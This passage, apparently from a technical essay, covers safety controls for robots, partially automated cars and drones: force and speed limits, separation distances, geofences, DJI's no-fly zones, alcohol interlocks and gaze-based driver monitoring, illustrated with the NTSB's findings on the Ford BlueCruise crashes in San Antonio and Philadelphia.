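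The last row is relevant to children, whose faces may be at the height of an adult's chest. It assumes a head of 4.4 kg and the stiffness that DGUV lists for the face. An arm moving at the chest limit of 0.49 m/s would hit an adult's face with about 250 N, nearly four times the limit for the face. How much less force a child's face can take is unknown, so a maker who expects children to be nearby should keep the arm from reaching them while it moves. Even for adults, DGUV asks that the layout of the workplace rule out contact with the head, including under foreseeable misuse.

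A safe speed has to be calculated for each situation, because a single low speed can still be unsafe in some of them. ISO 10218 defines "reduced speed" as no more than 250 millimeters per second. At 250 millimeters per second, the 20 kg arm would still press a trapped chest with about 177 N, over the limit of 140 N.

The 2025 edition deals with part of this by applying the term "collaborative" to an application, which includes the tool, the load and the task, and no longer to the robot alone. The company that installs the robot must measure the contact forces, and its handbook must state the masses and contact areas behind the limits. DGUV adds that the limits need checking again after a new program, a repair or a collision. A buyer who fits a different gripper has in effect built a new machine, even if the arm is certified.

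### Slowing down before anyone is in reach

Instead of limiting the force of a blow, a robot can stop before contact. The engineer then needs to know how far away a person must be when the robot starts to react. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the separation distance from ISO/TS 15066 in a convenient form:

S = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/2a + C

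Here v_h is the person's speed toward the robot, v is the robot's speed toward the person, T is the robot's reaction time and a is its deceleration. The first term is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The second and third terms add up to the distance the robot travels in that time, and C allows for sensing errors.

A robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s² takes 0.5 seconds to stop. A person walking toward it, usually assumed to move at 1.6 m/s, covers 0.8 meters in that time. The robot covers 0.1 meters while reacting and 0.2 while braking. With another 0.2 meters allowed for sensing, the robot needs a separation of 1.3 meters. At 0.5 m/s, the same robot needs about 0.8 meters. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives the same figure for a small arm at that speed.

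The person's own movement accounts for most of the required distance, as it did for the robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), where walking contributed 0.85 meters. Misuse can therefore make this control ineffective too. In the example, a person running at 3 m/s raises the required distance from 1.3 to 2.0 meters, and a load that halves the robot's braking raises it to about 2.1 meters. A maker who expects either should set a distance that allows for it or, for loads, have the robot weigh what it carries and adjust.

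Hartmann and colleagues point out that the distance formula is now a binding part of the standard, while the table of force and pressure limits is in an annex that is formally only informative, although the main text refers to it.

### Speed limits and emergency braking in cars

No car on a highway can meet a limit based on pain, but driving slower still reduces its kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed. The car in the Philadelphia crash was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so it had (72/45)², or about 2.6, times the kinetic energy it would have had at 45 mph.

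The simplest control is a fixed cap. Ford's BlueCruise caps hands-free driving at 80 mph, but this does not limit the car's speed. According to the NTSB, a driver who accelerates past 80 mph only switches the car into a mode that requires hands on the wheel and works up to 113 mph.

Intelligent speed assistance adjusts to each road's speed limit, which it gets from a map or from signs. A passive version warns the driver, while an active version makes the accelerator pedal resist or holds the car to the limit electronically. The active version in Ford's Mach-E lets the driver set a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the limit, and BlueCruise does not require it. In a 45 mph work zone, the full tolerance permits 65 mph, at which the car has 2.1 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. If the map still listed the road's usual limit of 55 mph and the camera missed the work-zone sign,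 the car could go 75 mph. The NTSB recommended that Ford choose tolerances that curb excessive speeding and take account of what the system can handle.

Automatic emergency braking is meant to act when a crash is close and the driver has not reacted. It has to detect the obstacle first, which gets harder as speed rises. A system that recognizes a stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact can slow the car by at most about 9 mph, even with the brakes fully on. Makers also worry about false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for an overpass may cause a crash behind it. For this reason, Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. This function, which keeps the distance to the car in front, is separate from emergency braking. Ford's choice is defensible if the driver is watching, but if not, it removes a layer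 of protection at the speeds where the car has the most energy.

A US rule that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the brakes must come on, but the rule sets no minimum speed reduction. The NTSB estimated what this might have meant in San Antonio. A car that can just stop from 62 mph needs to start braking about 146 feet away. If a car doing 74 mph brakes at the same point, it hits at about 39 mph, because brakes remove about the same energy over each foot of road and the faster car still has all its extra energy at the end. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data by Doecke and others, in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

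This evidence is good for judging what happens at a given speed but much weaker for judging how many crashes the systems prevent. The San Antonio figures come from a calculation, and the track tests were run at low speeds. When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating program tested emergency braking against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and Europe's program at no more than about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in both, which is a reason to trust its emergency braking in town but not at 74 mph.

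The data from these cars cannot show whether speed assistance reduces speeding, because the cars record neither whether the function was on nor what speed limit it had read. A maker that wants to find out should record both. It should also randomize the default setting across cars, because drivers who choose to leave the function on are probably more careful already.

### Humanoids

A humanoid robot can hurt people in all the ways that a robot arm can, and it can also fall on them. If a robot 1.7 meters tall and weighing 70 kg toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the ground at about 7 m/s and the fall would release about 580 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even one percent would exceed the 1.6 joules that the chest in the earlier example could take. Limiting the speed of the arms would not reduce this danger. A lighter, shorter robot would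 help, as would soft covering and a rule that nobody stands within falling distance.

Kicks have the same problem. If a foot with an effective mass of 5 kg hits an adult's face at 2 m/s, which is gentle for a martial-arts routine, the formula gives a force of about 840 N, 13 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the foot could move at no more than about 0.16 m/s, which is too slow for a performance. Zhou Di's proposed mandatory limits on torque and range of motion for performing robots would therefore make kicks less harmful, but hard barriers would still be necessary because standing near the robots would not be safe.

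Limits on strength can also make it harder for a legged robot to keep its balance. The robot may need to move its legs fast and hard to recover from a push, and a torque limit low enough to protect someone's foot could make it fall and injure someone else. An arm bolted to a table does not have this problem. The most likely compromise is to allow the legs more force than the arms and hands, and to keep people away from the legs.

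The industrial standards mostly exclude these machines. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 excludes service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for the home and applications that involve mobile platforms. It therefore does not cover a humanoid in a museum or restaurant, and may well not cover one that walks around a factory. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots either, although ISO notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. A successor has been in preparation since June 2025. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, the German standards body's entry for the project, describes its subject as physical contact with "robots or moving machine parts," which is broad enough to include humanoids. But better figures for what a human body can withstand will not help a maker stop a robot from falling over, and a maker cannot use the existing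 contact limits to prove that a balancing robot is safe.

### What the limits cost

Making a robot arm slow and weak enough to be harmless can also make it less useful. Zanella and colleagues calculated safe speeds for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no tool or load. If the controller has no data on which part of the body the robot might hit or whether the person could be trapped, the limit has to be set for a trapped face, at 0.10 m/s. If the data show that the robot could hit only the torso or an arm, and that the person can recoil, it can move more than ten times as fast. Heavier robots have to move slowly even where they can't reach the head. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) calculates limits of 0.26 and 0.32 m/s for two common models that might hit the back of a hand.

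Most of this slowdown comes from applying the worst-case limit all the time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes proposals to switch between the two methods according to distance, so that the robot obeys contact limits only when someone is close. If an arm moves one meter at 1.5 m/s when nobody is near and at 0.10 m/s otherwise, and people are near for a tenth of its movements, the average movement takes 1.6 seconds, compared with 10 seconds at the lower speed. But safety then depends on a sensor that detects people reliably, which a fixed limit does not need. Zanella and colleagues say that most factories do not have such systems, partly because the technology is immature and partly because small firms prefer something simpler and cheaper.

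Cheaper remedies include padding and rounded edges, which spread the force; a lighter gripper, which lowers the mass; and a layout that keeps the arm below shoulder height, so that the limits need not account for contact with the face. If the job still needs more speed, Hartmann and colleagues suggest that monitoring the distance or separating people from the robot will often work better than limiting force. But Behrens and Pliske expect that people will have less reason to bypass guards if they can approach robots freely, so a force limit that slows the work a little may protect workers better than a fence they learn to open.

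Limiting the speed of automated driving need not make a car much less useful. Keeping to 45 instead of 72 mph through a two-mile work zone adds one minute. On an open highway the delay is greater, and a car that holds 62 mph while everyone else does 75 may itself be a hazard. The NTSB wants federal guidelines that tie the top speed of partial automation to what the whole system can do. A driver who wants to go faster than the car can reliably brake for could still drive manually.

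## Restricting where, when and by whom the system can be used

Some uses are dangerous at any useful speed. A car that misses stop signs is unsafe in town even at 25 mph, and a robot that performs kicks is unsafe in a playground. A maker can prevent such uses with a permission check, which lets only the intended users run the system, and only in the intended places and conditions.

### The permission check

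The check runs when somebody tries to start the system and keeps running during operation, because highways end and rain begins. For a partially automated highway car, it might look like this:

| Condition | What the car senses | What it does if the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Satellite position, matched to a map | Refuses, since a side road may run a few meters from the highway |
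| Road type | Map, plus camera images of lane lines, traffic lights and oncoming cars | Follows whichever source is more restrictive |
| Speed | Wheel sensors and satellite position | Uses the higher reading |
| Weather | Rain sensor, temperature and how far the cameras can see | Lowers the top speed or refuses |
| Other safety functions | Settings and self-test results for emergency braking and the driver camera | Treats a missing reply as a fault |
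| Identity of the user | Key, phone or login | Offers only what any driver may use |
| Fitness of the user | Driver camera, steering and perhaps breath | Depends on what the person would do if the car refused |

If the system can't tell whether its use is permitted, it can usually refuse to start. Refusing is harder during operation, because a car at 70 mph can't simply stop steering. The system therefore has to detect that the permitted conditions are ending while the driver still has time to take over.

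How well a car's sensors can detect the road is a better basis for weather restrictions than the amount of rain. In Mobility Engineering's *Building Geofences to Speed AV Adoption*, Guillaume Devauchelle of the parts maker Valeo describes software that detects a drop of water on a lens, so that the car can disregard a camera close to its limits. But a car driving without one of its cameras differs from the car its maker tested, so it should be allowed to drive itself in fewer conditions.

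Each added check increases the share of legitimate requests that the system wrongly refuses. If each of six checks wrongly fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the system refuses about 6% of legitimate requests. A single threshold can also make the system repeatedly grant and withdraw permission. If a car requires 100 meters of visibility and fog keeps visibility close to that minimum, the car would keep offering and withdrawing automation. It should therefore require more visibility to engage, perhaps 120 meters, and withdraw automation only when visibility falls to 100.

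Makers need records to know how often drivers try to use a system where they shouldn't, but this evidence is usually missing. In April 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record when automation was available and when the car blocked an attempt to engage it. These records would show how often drivers make such attempts.

### A system that refuses and one that only warns

Manufacturers can prevent drivers from switching on a system designed for highways when they are on a street with cross traffic, or they can let it engage there and state the limit only in a message or the manual, as Tesla did for years with Autopilot off the highway.

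Preventing the system from turning on outside its permitted conditions stops misuse both by drivers who misunderstand the system and by those who understand it but don't care. It also inconveniences drivers very little, because they can still drive the car normally by hand.

There are reasonable arguments for warning users instead of restricting them. The maker's map may be out of date while the driver can see the road, or the user may have a good reason to use the system outside its limits that the maker never thought of. Also, if a car engages only on approved roads, a driver may conclude that it is safe wherever it engages. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened where the car had allowed hands-free driving, one of them in a work zone.

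That last argument supports a fuller check that covers work zones as well as road type. The other two depend on how much harm a wrong refusal does. If a car wrongly blocks automated steering, the driver has to steer. But wrongly grounding a drone may delay the search for a missing person, and a car that wrongly won't start may strand somebody on a winter night. Makers should therefore block use by default where the user has a safe alternative, and be more careful about blocking it where the user has none.

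### Geofences and the room they need

A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers an action when a vehicle approaches or crosses it. For a driverless taxi, the boundary is the edge of the service area, and the company's software can decline trips beyond it.

Boundaries need not stay still. Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, describe four kinds for driverless haulers in a quarry:

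- A static geofence surrounds a fixed place, such as a loading point that admits one hauler at a time. The next hauler asks a server for permission and waits in a queue.
- A dynamic geofence moves or appears as hazards develop. If a hauler's brakes fail, the system closes the area around it and orders other machines to drive away.
- A periodic geofence applies at certain times, for instance during a site visit.
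- A conditional geofence depends on some other fact, such as whether a hauler has matched the speed of the group it wants to join.

The static boundaries still apply if a hauler loses contact with the server or receives a wrong route. Javed and colleagues tested the scheme in simulators from Volvo's construction equipment business. The tests are good evidence for the logic, but they don't show how well positioning and radio work in a real quarry. A dynamic geofence could also stop a performing humanoid from starting a kick while anyone is within reach.

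A vehicle that starts braking at the boundary will cross it. It must begin to stop earlier, by the same stopping distance as for a robot arm plus an allowance for the error in its position:

d = vt + v²/2a + e

At a speed v of 10 m/s, with a delay t of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration a of 2 m/s² and a position error e of 5 meters, the three terms are 5, 25 and 5 meters, so the vehicle must begin to stop 35 meters before the line. At 20 m/s it would need 115 meters, because the braking distance grows with the square of speed.

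Position error is easy to underestimate because makers often state accuracy as the radius of a circle that contains half of all position readings. If the 5 meters was measured this way and the errors follow a bell curve, the error toward the line will exceed 5 meters about one time in eight. Reducing that to one in a thousand requires an allowance of about 13 meters, which brings the total to 43 meters.

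Warnings require a wider margin than automatic stops because the pilot needs time to react. The European drone standard EN 4709-003, sampled in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, uses "geofencing" for an automatic maneuver that keeps a drone out of an area and "geo-awareness" for a function that only alerts the pilot. When a test requires the pilot to react, the standard normally allows at least three seconds between the alert and the pilot's action. In the example, adding three seconds lengthens the margin from 35 to 65 meters.

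The standard also requires makers to test flights that meet the boundary at an angle of less than 5 degrees. A drone on such a path covers 30 meters while reacting and braking but gets less than 3 meters closer to the boundary, so it needs a margin of only about 8 meters. With a fixed margin of 35 meters, a pilot flying almost parallel to the boundary would hear alarms long before any danger and might learn to ignore them.

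### How drones lost their no-fly zones

The fullest test of blocking drones from restricted areas versus only warning their pilots comes from DJI, a Chinese company that makes more drones than any other. DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few rules for consumer drones. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas and would not fly into them. Fortune (2015) described an update that let users with verified accounts unlock some of these areas themselves.

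In January 2024, DJI began to replace its blocks on flying in restricted areas with in-app warnings in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. DJI made the same change in the United States on January 13, 2025 (DJI, 2025), turning its "Restricted Zones" into "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The old zones had covered airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

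DJI gave several reasons:

- Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had not made geofencing compulsory.
- Pilots could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport but then had to wait for DJI to review their request by hand, which could hold up emergency services.
- DJI's old zones followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's.
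- The earlier change in the EU had produced "no evidence of increased risk."

The mismatch justified replacing the map and the delay justified unlocking drones faster, but DJI could have done both and kept the block. If the FAA can approve a flight instantly, its approval could also unlock the drone. Only the principle of operator responsibility favors a warning over a block, and holding operators responsible after an accident doesn't keep drones out of the way of aircraft.

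DJI also wrote that the system had always been for education, not enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement, quoted in Fortune, that the drone would by default "not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations.

As an alternative, DJI pointed to Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity like a license plate. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* objects that the technology has limits and that many older drones probably don't comply. Even if Remote ID worked perfectly on every drone, it would identify a pilot only once the drone was in the air. It may deter people who fear a fine, but it doesn't stop those who stray into restricted airspace without knowing it.

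On January 9, 2025, four days before DJI removed its US geofences, a DJI Mini flying illegally over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles seriously damaged a firefighting aircraft. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* presents the collision as an illustration of the danger of drones without geofences, but it is better evidence that geofences can fail around temporary restrictions than that removing them caused harm. Hunterbrook also quotes the trade site DroneXL, which explained that such geofences depend heavily on a live data connection.

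DJI's claim of "no evidence" also does not show that the change was safe, since the company gave no figures. Because the change reached countries at different times, researchers could make a fair comparison by checking whether drone incursions near airports rose in Germany and France in early 2024 relative to countries that still had the blocks.

The European Union (2025) requires drones in its C1 class, most of which weigh less than 900 grams, to load official airspace data and warn the pilot of a likely breach of airspace limits. They must also warn the pilot when their positioning is too poor for this function to work. European law has never required drones to block a breach, but a drone that can do so must tell the pilot when it intervenes, and the intervention must not make the flight less safe. Similar rules cover the heavier C2 and C3 classes, but not C0 drones, which weigh less than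 250 grams. In the UK, product standards that took effect on January 1, 2026 include geo-awareness, according to *UAS class marking* from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The CAA's *Review of UK UAS Regulations Opinion and Instructions Document* describes this function as identifying restricted airspace and notifying the pilot.

These requirements are fairly weak. EN 4709-003 sets no reliability or availability target for geo-awareness, and it assumes that a drone doesn't need new airspace data during a flight. So a drone could meet the standard and still give no warning of a restriction that began after takeoff. *How to use the geoawareness feature in FreeFlight 7* (2023), a help page from the drone maker Parrot, says pilots can turn the function off in the settings.

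European policy may now be moving back toward blocking. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), published after drones had disrupted airports and come close to aircraft, commits the Commission to assessing the technical conditions for future geofencing. It also raises the possibility of extending geo-awareness to all drones above 100 grams. The plan describes geofencing as a way to stop "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas, which is realistic. Geofencing also stops careless pilots who would ignore a warning, but not someone who builds a drone without it.

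### Keys, logins and riders

Restrictions on who may use a robot begin with the controls in the operator's hand. A hold-to-run switch lets a machine move only while someone presses it. The handset for programming an industrial arm usually has a related three-position switch. The arm can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. The switch also stops the arm in some cases where the operator becomes unfit to control it, such as when they faint and let go.

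Such a switch cannot show that the person holding it knows how to use the robot safely. A login can offer better evidence if people's rights depend on their training. For example, restaurant staff might be able to start a robot's gentle dance, while only a trained technician could select the vigorous one or change a speed limit. Personal badges are better than a code shared by the whole shift because they identify who is logging in. Anyone should be able to stop the robot without logging in.

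Keys are useful where several people are at risk. In the warehouse example, a technician restarted the robot while a colleague was still in the aisle. If everyone who enters takes a key from the control panel, and the robot cannot start until all the keys are back, the technician no longer has to remember who went in.

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to turn away a nine-year-old traveling alone, so the company has to rely on accounts. In July 2025, Waymo began to offer accounts in Phoenix for passengers aged 14 to 17, linked to a parent's. But an account identifies only the person who ordered the ride, and someone else may get in. A cabin camera can help, and if the passenger's age is in doubt, a remote employee can speak to them before the car leaves. Once the car is moving, the safest response to an unaccompanied child is probably to finish the trip or meet a parent, since ending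 the ride early would leave the child on an unfamiliar street.

### Keeping drunk drivers from starting the car

Alcohol is a harder case because blocking the automation may not help. A drunk driver can still drive home manually, perhaps more dangerously. To prevent that, the check has to restrict manual driving as well.

Such a device already exists for convicted drunk drivers, who must blow into a breathalyzer before the engine will start. *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, reports how many starts these devices have blocked in the United States. They must have prevented far fewer crashes, since most drunk trips end without a crash and some drivers will have found another car. Still, NHTSA regards the devices as proven for this group.

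In 2021, Congress directed NHTSA to require technology in all new passenger cars that detects impairment without any action by the driver and then prevents or limits driving. The final rule was due by November 15, 2024, although the law allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 comments, but it has not yet proposed a rule.

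NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains why the agency has not yet issued a rule. NHTSA had found no commercially available product that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. Sensors that measure alcohol in breath or through the skin are still in development, and most driver cameras look for drowsiness or inattention instead. NHTSA also needs a repeatable test, and has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. It gave no date for a rule.

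The mandate has survived so far. On January 22, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off its funding, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reports that a repeal bill was still in committee. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* explains that rumors that every new car will have such a device in 2027 are wrong.

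NHTSA's main technical worry about drunk-driving detection is false alarms. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency warned that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors. That looks too low, since one error per thousand trips would be 227 million a year. The agency's report also cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020. Even if the technology caught all of them, nearly two thirds of its refusals would be of sober drivers. To cut that share to one in ten, it could wrongly refuse only about one sober trip in 16,000.

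A second test would reduce wrongful refusals. If a passive sensor wrongly flags one sober trip in a thousand, and the car then asks for a breath sample that wrongly fails one sober driver in a hundred, the car would refuse to drive on only one sober trip in 100,000, provided the two errors are unrelated. It is unclear whether a breath sample would satisfy a law that calls for passive detection. Missing a drunk driver leaves the road no more dangerous than it is today, but refusing a sober driver can create a new danger, for example if they are trying to reach a hospital.

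NHTSA considers preventing a car from moving likely to be effective before a trip begins, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane may have serious unintended consequences. In 2026, the NTSB repeated its call for new cars to have passive alcohol detection, advanced driver monitoring or both.

### Tying automation to other safety functions

An interlock is a device or software condition that prevents operation unless a stated requirement is met. One of the simplest and most useful interlocks for a partially automated car prevents it from steering itself while emergency braking is switched off. In 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford add this interlock to BlueCruise, which drivers could use with emergency braking disabled. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on using automation together with emergency braking, speed assistance and driver monitoring.

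The interlock can make three increasingly demanding checks: that the driver has left emergency braking on, that the emergency braking system's sensors and brakes pass their self-tests, and that the system can work effectively at the car's current speed. The first two would probably not have been enough in San Antonio, because the car was likely going too fast for its emergency braking to work effectively. The third would have limited automated driving to speeds at which it could.

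If emergency braking becomes unavailable, automated steering should switch off after a warning that gives the driver time to take over, but switching off automated steering must leave emergency braking on. An interlock also cannot respond to a fault that the car fails to detect. If both functions use one camera, and it produces wrong data about the road without failing its self-test, the driver loses both protections while the car still shows them as working.

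Some drivers switch off emergency braking because false alarms annoy them, and they may resent having to keep it on to use hands-free driving. That requirement is reasonable for a system that lets them take their hands off the wheel, though the maker should also fix the false alarms.

Better braking may arrive later than planned. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline for its emergency-braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not advanced as much as expected, while Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. Makers do not have to wait for the rule to add the interlock, because it can initially use the braking their cars already have.

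## Detecting that the driver is not attending

An interlock can confirm that emergency braking is on, but a Level 2 car also depends on its driver watching the road for the whole trip. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is watching. It measures proxies for attention, usually the force of the driver's hands on the wheel or the direction of their eyes. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes, the system rated the driver attentive in the last five seconds.

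### Torque on the steering wheel

Power steering already measures how hard the driver twists the wheel, so a carmaker can cheaply add a check for hands on the wheel. When the car steers itself, a hand resting on the rim usually adds a small twist. If the software detects none for a set time, it treats the driver as having let go and shows a reminder. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, the first reminder comes after 15 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 1,500 feet.

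The sensor can warn drivers who are holding the wheel and fail to warn drivers who are not attending. A light or evenly balanced grip may produce too little torque to register. Quartz reported that in a study of Tesla's Autopilot, roughly half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A driver can also hold the wheel firmly while reading a phone, and an occasional tug may be enough to keep the system on. The NTSB found that on the trip that ended in a 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. Some cars instead have a wheel that senses touch electrically, which should reduce the false warnings but still doesn't measure where the driver is looking.

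### Cameras that follow the eyes

A camera gets closer to attention. The details vary between makers, but in outline it works like this:

1. A camera on the steering column, mirror or windshield pillar films the driver's face, usually in infrared light so that it also works at night.
2. Software estimates which way the head is turned and, from the pupils and eyelids, which way the eyes point.
3. It matches that direction to a map of zones, such as the windshield, the instruments, the central screen and the footwells. In the Mach-E, only the windshield counts as attentive.
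4. A timer runs while the gaze is in any other zone and triggers an alert at a set limit.

Testers call a glance made by turning the head an "owl" movement and one made mainly with the eyes a "lizard" movement. Lizard movements are harder to detect because the software must rely on the eyes alone.

The Mach-E's gaze tracking can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. That is an error of 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windshield, but about 7 meters, or two lanes, at 100 meters up the road. The camera therefore cannot distinguish a driver looking at a stopped car from one looking at the car beside it, let alone detect whether the driver has noticed that the car is stopped.

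Ford did not design this camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford function is meant to detect drowsiness from the way the driver steers, so it doesn't help when BlueCruise is steering.

### San Antonio: five seconds rated attentive

The San Antonio driver had set off about half an hour before the crash and was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. Police saw no sign of intoxication, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The driver of the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times Texas's legal limit, but investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped.

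The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet away. At 74.7 mph, the Ford's driver had about 12 seconds to react. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

In the last five seconds the Ford driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. The driver looked back at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise alerts drivers who look away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarts the count. The software therefore rated the driver attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

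The car gave alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that the driver's eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The first long look away must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact, so the 14 to 20 seconds fall within a slightly longer period, but they are still a large share of it.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

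The 23-year-old Philadelphia driver hit the stopped cars at 72.4 mph at 3:16 in the morning. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph, and she acknowledged drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours later found an alcohol level of 0.126 grams per deciliter, above the legal limit of 0.08, and a later blood test also found cannabis. One of the stopped cars had broken down, and the other driver had pulled up behind it to help. Both men were outside their cars or getting out when the Ford hit. As in San Antonio, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

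The car had alerted the driver 26 seconds earlier for looking away. But for the last five seconds, it classified her gaze as on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. The only image it saved, from two seconds before impact, shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and one hand around a dark object at the top of the steering wheel.

In November 2024, investigators tested whether that object could have been a phone. At a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, they seated a test driver in a parked Mach-E and matched the seat, wheel and posture to the saved image. The test driver then looked at a series of targets while the investigators recorded how the car classified each look. Appendix C of the NTSB report gives the results:

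| Where the test driver looked | Zone the car assigned |
|---|---|
| Phone at the top of the wheel, held upright or sideways | Windshield |
| Top of the wheel, with no phone | Instruments |
| Marks low on the windshield | Windshield |
| Marks just below the windshield | Instruments, except that one look with the phone held sideways alternated between the two zones |

The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it can't see anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It correctly detected the direction of the driver's gaze but missed the phone in the driver's line of sight.

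The test used only one driver and one phone, in a parked car. It shows that someone could read a phone there without triggering an alert, but not that the driver in the crash was doing so. Police could not download her phone's data, and the NTSB calls phone use likely rather than certain. Alcohol could also explain why a person facing the road failed to brake. If so, a monitor that recognized phones would not have been enough.

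### Counting glances

Better cameras would not fix the reset in San Antonio, because the flaw is in the rule. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and then back at the road for 0.5 seconds. If any glance at the road resets a five-second timer, the timer never goes off, even though the driver's eyes are off the road for 54 seconds of every minute. At 70 mph, the car travels about 460 feet each time the driver looks away.

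A better rule adds the looks away together, for example by warning after a total of 10 seconds of off-road gaze in any 30-second period. The same driver, who looks away for 4.5 seconds before each glance back, has looked away for 9 of the first 10 seconds. The warning comes after one more second of looking away, 11 seconds from the start.

The new rule needs its own decision about resets. If two continuous seconds of looking at the road clear the total, a driver can still avoid most warnings:

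| Rule | A pattern that never triggers it | Eyes off the road per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds continuously, reset by any glance | 4.5 seconds away, 0.5 back | 54 seconds |
| 10 seconds in any 30, cleared by a 2-second look | Three looks away of 3 seconds, with 0.5 seconds between them, then 2 seconds back | 45 seconds |
| 10 seconds in any 30, never cleared | Three looks away of 3 seconds in every 30 | 18 seconds |

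The third rule is the safest in theory, but it may keep warning drivers who are already looking at the road again. One compromise would let a two-second look at the road silence the alarm without resetting the total.

In the San Antonio crash, the rule for silencing an alarm may have mattered more than the rule for starting one. The rule of 10 seconds in any 30 would have triggered a warning no later than 8 seconds before impact, but the car gave a warning at that point anyway. The driver then went back to the screen. No look at the road in the last five seconds lasted longer than 0.4 seconds, so an alarm that stopped only after two continuous seconds of looking at the road would still have been sounding, unless the driver had looked for that long just before those five seconds.

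### What the NTSB asked for, and Ford's reply

The NTSB made the same request of Ford, for its new vehicles, and of NHTSA, for a rule covering all new Level 2 cars. Their monitoring systems should at least:

- warn about short looks away that add up over a longer period
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object, such as a phone, in front of it
- time the first and later alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible, using more than one kind of signal

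The board also wants new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators. The other recommendations deal with speed, emergency braking, data recording and federal guidelines.

Ford replied that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration," which does not commit it to any change, and noted that one of its two drivers was drunk (Shepardson, Reuters, March 31, 2026). NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have occurred with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise at the time.

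The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, although NHTSA presented early research results on the subject in November 2025. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

### What the safety ratings require

Two rating programs fill part of the gap, one from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which awards cars stars for safety, and one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. The table compares the crashed Fords with Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) and IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024).

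| | Crashed Fords | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 to 4 seconds | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted | 10 seconds in 30, or another method the maker proposes | No test |
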